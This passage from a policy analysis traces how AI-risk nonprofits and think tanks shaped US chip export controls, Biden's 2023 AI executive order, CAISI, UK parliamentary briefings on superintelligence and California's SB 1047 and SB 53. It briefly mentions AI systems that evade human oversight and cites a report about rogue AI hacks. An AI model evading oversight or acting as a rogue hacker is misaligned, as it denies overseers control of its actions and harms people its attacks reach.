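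This argument was about a rival state, so readers did not have to believe in runaway AI to accept it, though it also appealed to people who did. According to the Washington Examiner, many effective altruists support the controls because China is interested in military AI and its research has few guardrails.

The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up in 2018, reached a similar conclusion in its 2021 report, which recommended export controls on China. Matheny was one of the commissioners, so the two bodies were not fully independent.

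### From authors to officials

CSET announced that Matheny would hold White House posts at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET senior fellow, became the council's senior director for technology. Saif Khan, Ben Buchanan of CSET and Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission, had also joined the administration by the end of 2021.

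Matheny brought Buchanan into government on loan from Georgetown under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) drew on records showing that Georgetown continued to pay his salary and the government reimbursed the university every month. Taxpayers therefore funded his position, whereas a Horizon fellow's sponsor pays for the fellow.

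The Wire China (2025), which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, gives the fullest account of what they did. The team had instructions to start on controls for chipmaking equipment before Biden took office. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed them. They extended the plan to AI chips and applied the foreign direct product rule, which gives the US jurisdiction over goods made anywhere with American technology. Chhabra got the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to agree to the plan. Biden approved it by early 2022, but officials were still trying to persuade Japan and the Netherlands to join.

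Nvidia was about to start full production of its most powerful chip, the H100, and US officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. They had another reason to hurry in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan and China fired missiles into the waters around the island. A former official said this created an "enabling environment". That month, Nvidia learned that it needed licences to sell its top chips to China.

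The Commerce Department issued the full rule on 7 October 2022. It covered high-performance chips and the equipment to make them, with a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would normally refuse a licence. The law journal note *The United States Announces Export Controls* identifies it as an interim final rule, which an agency can bring into force before considering public comments. This gave people inside government more chance than usual to shape the text, and companies less.

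The rule's equipment controls closely match what Khan and Flynn had proposed, but its chip controls go further. In 2020 they had written about controls on particular uses and users, whereas the rule cut off the whole country. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis called the complete end of AI chip sales one of the biggest surprises. Other CSET reports had called for tighter control of chips, but Khan and Flynn's paper was not the model for a national ban.

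### How much was CSET's doing

The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese technology company, in 2019. Firms avoided the restriction by shipping from outside the United States, so the administration closed that gap in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule. It also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch government to stop the equipment maker ASML from selling its best machines to China. McGuire said the Trump administration "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools".

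Concern about China's military was probably the most important cause of the chip controls, since it united officials who had no particular interest in AI risk. Alan Estevez, who ran the controls at the Commerce Department, told The Wire China that AI would drive the future of military operations. Dean Ball, a lead writer of President Trump's 2025 AI plan, calls the military explanation "a nice lie" and thinks the real aim was economic. Biden did tell his team to "go for the jugular" on economic and technological competition, though he wanted the controls kept narrow. Either motive would explain why Washington wanted to act, even without think-tank influence.

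Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) considers CSET and the commission the two most influential institutions outside government on this question. The case for their influence easily passes the hoop tests, because the authors held the idea early and later had government jobs where they could pursue it. But people tend to remember their own role in events as large, and The Wire China's account relies on many of those who designed the policy. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose 2022) named Sullivan as an architect, and the plan would not have advanced without his support.

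The administration would very likely have tightened the equipment controls somewhat without CSET. CSET more plausibly affected the rule's timing and reach. The administration started with a worked-out analysis and people who could turn it into regulations, and it acted before H100s reached China in large numbers. Matheny, a former senior intelligence official, might well have got a White House job anyway, but CSET gave him colleagues he could bring with him.

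It is less clear whether Open Philanthropy, CSET's funder, got what it wanted. In 2019 it complained that security officials were too focused on technological superiority, and warned that pursuing this single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. In September 2022 Sullivan said that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Former CSET staff had helped build the policy that served this aim. They may have thought an American lead was safer, or security officials may have used only the parts of the research that suited them.

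### The controls after 2022

The rules needed repeated revision. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its chips and sold the modified versions to China. Officials then spent months arguing about which chips to restrict.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce bars Nvidia's A100 and H100 from China, along with advanced chipmaking equipment |
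| October 2023 | Commerce bars the modified A800 and H800 and covers foreign branches of Chinese companies |
| December 2024 | Commerce restricts high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made equipment |
| January 2025 | Biden's officials issue the "AI diffusion" rule, covering chip sales worldwide |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration rescinds the diffusion rule |
| August 2025 | Trump lifts his own ban on Nvidia's weaker H20 in return for 15% of the revenue |
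| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25% share |

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes US export controls as blocking first the chips, then the tools to make them, then the components of those tools. The United States acted alone at first, and Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to impose their own controls.

Opinions differ on whether the export controls on China worked. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) calls them largely a failure "since day one" and argues that losing the whole Chinese market harms American security as well as business. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made developing AI in China more expensive and uncertain, but describes how Chinese developers adapted with models that need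 less computation. Nvidia's sales to China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, though China's share of its revenue fell from 21% to 13%.

The chip controls have survived a change of government, but in weakened form. Trump's 2025 AI plan kept the existing restrictions and proposed new ones on components. He has made exceptions through the same licensing system, so a president can easily loosen the controls without repealing them. Khan, by then out of government, said that unlimited sales of a cut-down version of Nvidia's next chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

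Supporters have turned to Congress because a statute would bind a president who wanted to sell. Banks's GAIN AI Act was one unsuccessful attempt.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Matheny left the White House in June 2022, four months before the chip rule came out, and became head of RAND, a large research institute that does much of its work for the federal government. Open Philanthropy then gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May. It gave another $10.5 million in October, as its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records, and $2.5 million more in 2024. Matheny could decide how to spend these gifts, and he put the 2024 money into a research fund and a training programme in technology policy.

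RAND is too big to count as an AI risk nonprofit, but its new AI work had the same funder and some of the same people. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had served with Matheny in the Biden White House. In April 2023 he circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet and stressed that it was "not a RAND report". RAND said that the plan was unfinished and that its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings.

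President Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023. Section 4 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, to develop guidelines for safe AI. It also required companies to report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. This rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that state legislators later reused.

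A few days before the signing, Matheny told RAND staff that their analyses had "informed" new export controls and a key executive action due the following week. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in the order. In a 2024 letter demanding documents from RAND, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that, according to Politico, Alstott and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's September 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

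A RAND spokesperson told Politico that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. That statement is consistent with his remark to staff, which was about RAND's analyses.

Cruz and RAND both had reasons to slant their accounts. Cruz was attacking the order as a plan to control speech and wanted its outside authors to look powerful, while RAND depends on a reputation for neutrality. But they agree that RAND supplied recommendations before the president signed the order, which is stronger evidence than most claims of influence have. The match with Alstott's testimony adds little, since he testified only six weeks before the signing, when much of the order may already have been drafted.

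RAND probably influenced the content of section 4. The White House wanted to act on AI regardless and had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from the leading companies. RAND experts Alstott and Matheny had both recommended licensing, but the order required only reports.

In April 2024, two RAND researchers warned that President Biden's executive order on AI "could be overturned by a new president" and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Trump revoked the order hours after returning to office in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025), less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

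### The safety institute becomes CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute continued to operate after the order ended. The Biden administration had created it within NIST in late 2023 to test advanced models and write guidance, and Congress provided up to $10 million. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began. The leading companies agreed to share details of their models, but no law required them to.

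In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main contact point in government and told it to focus its voluntary testing on security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also had to assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies. The testing that AI risk nonprofits cared most about continued under the new name.

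CAISI's funding hardly changed. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, alongside $55 million for NIST's wider AI research, according to Fortune (2026). The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, judged CAISI underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad. The British institute has about eight times CAISI's budget.

In April 2026 the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has filled in since. CAISI also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

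By October its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes how the department applied the change even to emails and job titles.

The center has nonetheless become more important to the administration, and it has a role in the government's framework for testing frontier models before companies deploy them. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with Commerce. ABC News' *Staff at the US center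 for AI safety* (2026) reports that critics fear the White House could alter or bury findings to please the industry, while others expect the center to gain standing and perhaps money.

CAISI meets the definition of a durable policy because it has staff, a budget and work to do under a second president. But no statute establishes it. A House committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, the administration can decide what the center tests and whether the public sees the results.

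### Presidents and appointees

The chip controls and the order on AI were executive measures, and a new president could have cancelled either on his first day. The controls survived because Republicans in Congress had welcomed them and wanted more of them. The order had no such support. CAISI had some support, including from OpenAI, which asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, and from Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wrote the House bill. Support from both parties seems to have mattered more to a measure's survival than whether the people who wrote it worked in the White House.

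Appointees are easy to remove. In 2025 Trump fired the National Security Council's senior director for technology, whom he had appointed months earlier, and later closed the directorate, which had done much of the work on export controls under Biden. The Commerce bureau that runs the controls lost at least 30% of the staff who handled policy and licences. "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists," a former official told The Wire China. People who disagree with the nonprofits can also gain influence through appointments. The venture capitalist David Sacks became Trump's AI adviser and called for ending the diffusion rule five days before Commerce rescinded it.

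It is also hard to tell a think tank's advice from an official's own judgment once its researchers hold office. Cruz argued that borrowed staff were shaping policy for their organisations' funders. Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. Chhabra, who now works there, says in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the company regards hardware as America's main advantage for the next several years. Buchanan replies that he followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Washington Examiner itself points out that donors often choose people who already agree with them. If Buchanan favoured controls before Open Philanthropy paid for his research, the funding raised his prominence more than it changed his opinions.

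Officials also overrule one another. In 2023 the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, but three other departments and the White House rejected the idea. Internal papers might show whose arguments prevailed, but the public cannot request the Biden National Security Council's records until January 2030.

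## Testimony, written evidence and private briefings

Testimony is easier to trace than an appointee's advice, because parliaments usually publish it with a name and a date. Testifying also requires only one credible expert, a few days of preparation and an invitation, though a nonprofit may need months of private meetings to get the invitation.

In Congress, committee staff suggest witnesses and the chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whom to invite. The minority may call its own witnesses on at least one day. Witnesses submit a written statement, speak for a few minutes and answer questions. A policy hearing has no legal effect, but a senator's aide may later put a witness's idea into a bill, or an official may put it into an order.

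A British select committee accepts written evidence from anyone, questions some of the contributors in person and publishes recommendations. The government normally replies within two months and can reject all the recommendations. In the European Parliament, the political groups on a committee agree on which experts to invite. These experts often testify about a Commission proposal while the committee is preparing amendments to it.

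### Why committees call witnesses

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, sorted by employer into 18 types. Government officials made up 25%, think tanks and universities 8.5%, and other nonprofits 7.5%.

They then compared House hearings on a specific bill with hearings that had no bill attached. They reasoned that a chair without a bill has not yet taken a public position and is freer to learn, while a chair with a bill wants to find out who will support it and build a case for it. Consistent with this, officials and researchers made up a larger share of witnesses when there was no bill, and unions, trade associations and membership groups made up a larger share when there was one. The difference for nonprofits other than think tanks was not statistically significant. Hearings on bills also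 had more witnesses, and more varied ones.

Party conflict helps outside experts get invited to testify. When the president's party did not control the House, researchers' share of witnesses rose by two percentage points, from an average of 9.3%, while officials' share fell by 2.6 points. Outside experts also benefit when Congress has expertise of its own. After Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the two House committees that had relied on it most cut their invitations to researchers by at least 24% relative to other committees. Ban and her co-authors suggest that these committees no longer had the staff to find suitable scientists. A technology fellow in a committee office could restore some of that capacity.

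The study infers a chair's intentions from whether there was a bill and does not measure whether testimony changed any votes. *Hearings on the Hill*, a later book by the same authors, argues that committees use hearings to spread information as well as gather it. Under the study's pattern, experts from AI risk nonprofits are most welcome before there is a bill to amend. Once there is one, the chair turns to groups with large memberships, which most of these nonprofits lack.

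### The Senate in 2023

On 25 July 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley's Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard three prominent AI scientists. The two senators published their plan for licensing advanced AI on 8 September, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised it at another of their hearings four days later. OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed licensing to the same subcommittee in May, so the idea did not originate with the July witnesses.

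Meanwhile Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums, closed to the press and the public, between September and December. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Altman attended the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. Schumer asked them who thought government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. The December forum on catastrophic risk included Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction.

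| Speaker in 2023 | Main requests | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (July hearing) | Testing and auditing of powerful models; a more secure chip supply | No federal statute requires the tests; the Commerce Department tightened chip controls that October |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal (July hearing) | National and international regulation, with liability for harm; more safety research | Congress passed no such regulation |
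| Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley (July hearing) | A federal AI agency; off-switches; removal of rule-breaking systems from the market | Congress enacted none of these |
| Malo Bourgon, MIRI (December forum) | Domestic regulation, an international coalition and controls on advanced computing hardware | No coalition of this kind exists |

The senators who ran the forums published a "roadmap" in May 2024. It called for spending $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence and left Senate committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release.

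Licensing divided even people who wanted regulation. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who attended the first forum, argued in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that a licensing regime would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said licensing "looks like picking winners". Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that rules aimed at frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups. Who is right depends largely on the threshold, because a fixed computing threshold would catch more companies each year as computation gets cheaper.

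Jeff Alstott of RAND had the clearest effect on a legislator. On 19 September he testified about catastrophic AI risks, especially biological ones, to a Homeland Security subcommittee, alongside Dewey Murdick, who by then ran CSET. Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The word "underscored" suggests that he was already worried. In December 2024 Romney and four other senators introduced a bill to create an office in the Commerce Department that would review the most powerful models. The bill never came to a vote, and Romney retired the following month. Ted Cruz said that all six of Alstott's recommendations appeared in Biden's short-lived executive order, which would mean that they had more success with the White House.

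Critics worried that this attention drew lawmakers away from the harm that existing AI systems were doing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that people felt Congress would give AI "one shot" and then move on. He feared that it would use that chance on speculative dangers instead.

### Hearings on superintelligence

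By 2025, witnesses could discuss superintelligence in Congress without having to justify the topic. That June, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a Washington group that lobbies on advanced AI, testified to the House committee on competition with China. At the hearing, Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent actor that every government would have to deal with. Congress has not passed legislation on that danger.

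One ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in Canada in about nine months, according to lgonza. Witnesses at the series of hearings that followed included two people from ControlAI, two from the Future of Life Institute and Bourgon of MIRI, as Andrea records. The briefings seem to have led to both an inquiry and invitations for people who shared ControlAI's view. By May 2026, the group had also briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 offices, with little more than one full-time employee in Washington.

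### From the Lords committee to one-to-one briefings

Early British efforts relied on written evidence. In 2017 the House of Lords set up a committee on AI, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones. It received more than 200 submissions, including one from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In its April 2018 report, the committee concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". It proposed ethical principles instead, including that AI should never have autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. It also asked the government to host a global summit in London by the end of 2019. Britain did not host an AI summit until November 2023, a year after ChatGPT had made the subject urgent.

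ControlAI now lists Clement-Jones and Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, as supporters on its website. It recruited most of its supporters through private meetings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes how she ran the briefing programme. The team started in autumn 2024 with no contacts in Parliament and wrote to as many members as it could. At each meeting, usually two staff members explained the risk of extinction from superintelligence and asked the politician to sign a public statement.

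The statement cites the scientists and company heads who consider preventing extinction from AI a global priority. It adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and calls on the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised for the most powerful AI, but does not call for a ban. Parliamentary staff and MPs warned García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but she kept it in.

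By February 2026 she had held more than 150 meetings, 140 of them first briefings. Politicians attended 126 of the first briefings, and the other 14 were with staff alone. MPs accounted for 42% of the first briefings, peers for 35% and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22%. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, signatories began introducing their colleagues, and recruitment sped up.

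lgonza puts the share who signed after a briefing at 48.5%, leaving out anyone who already supported the campaign. If about 150 of the meetings held by May 2026 were first briefings, they produced roughly 73 of the 125 signatures. The other 50 or so people would have signed without a meeting or before it began. Emails from constituents brought in only five to ten, so most of the rest probably heard about the campaign from colleagues or the press. The 48.5% would be lower for Parliament as a whole, because politicians who accept a meeting are likely to be more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation.

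There is independent evidence that briefings work this way. In a field experiment, the political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed US state legislators on pending bills. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* reports that the briefings made legislators more likely to cosponsor the bills, and that the effect spread to their office mates. But cosponsoring a bill, like signing a statement, falls far short of passing legislation.

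ControlAI's supporters began to speak in public. On 8 January 2026 a peer told the Lords that the head of Anthropic put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25% (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later another peer opened a debate by urging the government to take the lead, and named ControlAI as part of an emerging coalition (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ministers repeatedly had to say whether they would consider a ban.

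After one parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", García Martínez began suggesting next steps earlier in her meetings. ControlAI later drafted a bill against superintelligence, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and Alex Sobel introduced it in the Commons on 8 September 2026. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. Their number was about three-quarters of the 93 who had signed the milder statement by May, so support held up fairly well when the request became more demanding. The government said the bill was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

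### The British government's response

Ministers nonetheless moved towards some of the campaign's aims that autumn. On 12 October, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised only to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it. These would cover AI systems that evade human oversight and the reporting of near misses. Sobel had tried to add his emergency shutdown power to the same bill in March, but the October announcement did not adopt it.

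On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He announced a cabinet committee on AI and said that Britain would seek an international "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. The September letter had asked him to use the presidency to pursue an international agreement, so ControlAI may have influenced him, as it claims, but the match doesn't prove it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) attributes his alarm to conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies. It also mentions a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he suspected AI tools had enabled. The four guardrails he proposed include openness about risks and independent checks on developers, but no ban on superintelligence.

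In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules. For example, ministers had no statutory power to inspect models or stop their deployment, and companies had no general duty to report incidents. Many nonprofits had been asking for such measures, but that does not show that they influenced the report.

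The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated alone, and he opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Reynolds fears that compulsion would drive companies away, while the committee points out that companies cooperating voluntarily can stop at any time. Two years of briefings had made superintelligence a familiar subject at Westminster but had not persuaded the government to legislate on it.

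### Tegmark at the European Parliament

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated systems mainly by their intended use, which left it unclear how to treat a model with many possible uses. At a hearing in Brussels in March 2022, Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, urged members of the European Parliament to bring general-purpose AI within the act. The version the EU adopted in 2024 imposes duties on the providers of such models.

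Tegmark's evidence was early and specific, but it was not the only pressure for the change. Member governments had begun discussing general-purpose AI in late 2021, and ChatGPT appeared eight months after he spoke. He plausibly helped bring the issue to MEPs' attention sooner, but he is less likely to have determined whether the law would cover it. He also had an advantage over Alstott and ControlAI because the EU was already committed to passing an AI law. An MEP who agreed with him could table an amendment within months, whereas Romney and Sobel each had to start with a new bill and find a majority for it.

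## Drafting and sponsoring state laws

Mitt Romney's bill died in Congress, which passes very few AI laws. State legislatures can move faster, and in 2025 the California Senate approved a frontier AI bill 37 to 0. A nonprofit with a draft bill and a willing legislator can often get a committee hearing within months.

A state's law can also work as a national one if the state is big enough. A company trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a safety plan it must publish for California covers its customers in Ohio too. Political scientists call this the California effect, after the state's strict rules on car exhaust. The governor's office says California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies and presents SB 53 as "a model for the nation to follow" (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The groups behind the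 bill also hoped it would become a national model, and gave federal inaction as a reason to pass a state law.

### Sponsors and model bills

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author, and an outside group that proposes the bill and works for its passage is called its sponsor. A sponsor typically supplies a draft, finds an author, recruits witnesses, gathers letters of support, negotiates with opponents and lobbies the governor to sign the bill. Committee analyses name the sponsors, so the public can see who is behind a bill more easily than in Congress. But a sponsor has no vote, and the author can accept amendments that the sponsor dislikes.

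A successful text can then spread to other states. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where companies and conservative state legislators write model bills for members to introduce in their own states. He compared leaked ALEC models with the text of state bills and found that legislators relied on ALEC's wording most when they lacked the time, staff and experience to write their own. A finished draft is free labour, like the congressional fellow in Hall and Deardorff's theory, so it helps most in offices with few staff.

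California has a full-time legislature and professional committee staff, so it should depend less on outside drafts than most states do. Its two main AI safety bills did change a great deal after their sponsors found a legislator to author them.

### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the small 501(c)(4) arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode; and Economic Security California Action, an economic justice group that championed the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute.

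According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have updated the definition of a covered model.

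ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) objected that the original draft asked developers to predict what a model could do before training it, and to certify the prediction under penalty of perjury. It pointed out that the leading academic paper in favour of regulating frontier models called such predictions very difficult. Wiener dropped the perjury penalty that August, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and eight of California's members of Congress still opposed the bill. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes the members' opposition as an unusual intervention in state business.

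Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be equally dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it where the stakes were high. Meeting the first objection would require a wider law, and meeting the second would require a narrower one. But Newsom also wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if it was based on evidence. This gave the sponsors a fairly clear idea of what kind of bill he might sign.

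### The governor's experts and SB 53

Newsom asked three scholars to gather the evidence: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that June. It recommended a policy of "trust but verify", under which companies disclose how they manage risk and the government has ways to check. The reviewers of the March draft included Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Yoshua Bengio, both close to the AI risk nonprofits, though the list of reviewers does not show what they changed.

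Wiener already had a new bill under way, SB 53, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) described in April as a measure to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan CalCompute. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, joined by the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that promotes AI safety laws. No opponent had written to the committee in time. On 9 July Wiener added disclosure duties based on the experts' report (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom had requested that report, so vetoing the bill would have meant rejecting advice he had asked for.

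In a September letter to Newsom, Encode AI (2025) and its allies matched each of the bill's main provisions to a passage in the report. The letter is good evidence that the report shaped SB 53, but it weakens any claim that the sponsors invented the law's contents. They deserve more credit for having a bill in progress when the report came out and for building a coalition behind the bill.

They also argued that the bill asked for little that was new. Encode AI (2025) wrote in a July press release that it "codifies voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic endorsed the bill and said that it formalised what many developers already did. The company argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure. If that is right, the law mainly stops companies from abandoning existing practices, which is harder to observe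 than a change in what they do.

The committee's last analysis of SB 53 lists 56 supporters, including unions, children's charities and the University of California, and nine organisations that opposed the bill or wanted amendments. The count slightly overstates the coalition's size because Encode appears three times under different names. Even so, an AI risk nonprofit acting alone could not have brought in the state's labour federation, and Economic Security California Action gained CalCompute from the alliance.

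### What the amendments removed

SB 53 was at its strongest in the summer of 2025. In July, the Assembly committee's analysis proposed amendments that added yearly outside audits from 2030. The delay was meant to give an auditing industry time to develop. Wiener narrowed the bill on 5 September, shortly before the final votes, to address opponents' concerns. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
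|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in yearly revenue | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Testing | Assess models before release; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety protocol and test results | Publish a safety framework and summaries of results |
| Outside audits | Required | Yearly from 2030 | None |
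| Liability | Attorney general could sue over harm | None for harm itself | None for harm itself |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the attorney general within 15 days | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and some contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |

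(SB 53 also gives a company only 24 hours to alert the authorities to an incident that puts lives in immediate danger.)

SB 53's penalties are much smaller than those in SB 1047, the earlier bill. Under SB 1047, a company that spent $1 billion on computing to train a model could have faced a penalty of $100 million if the model caused serious harm, and $300 million for a repeat. Under SB 53, it can pay at most $1 million per violation, and only for breaking the disclosure rules or its own published framework. That maximum is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to all the bill's duties. Trade groups still called the fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

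The changes to whistleblower protection attracted less attention. In April the bill protected any employee of a covered developer who reported a critical risk. The signed law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices such a risk has to rely on older state law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late amendments left little of one of the law's main promises. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

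A late change made the law slightly broader. The signed version counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, down from 100 in earlier versions. The $1 billion damage threshold stayed the same.

### Tracing one number

California's AI legislation took its threshold of 10^26 operations from a federal executive order. Biden's October 2023 order required reports from companies that trained a model with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". SB 1047 used the same threshold four months later. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the first version of SB 53 defined a developer only by its spending on computing, with a threshold of $100 million. The July 2025 version of the bill included the 10^26 threshold, and Newsom signed it into law that September with the same wording as the revoked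 order.

The shared number alone would be weak evidence of copying, because two drafters might both choose a round number like 10^26. The shared phrase is much stronger evidence. People in the field normally count "floating-point operations" and leave out integers, so two drafters are unlikely to have arrived at the full wording independently. In the terms used for testing influence, the phrase is close to a smoking gun for the claim that California copied the order.

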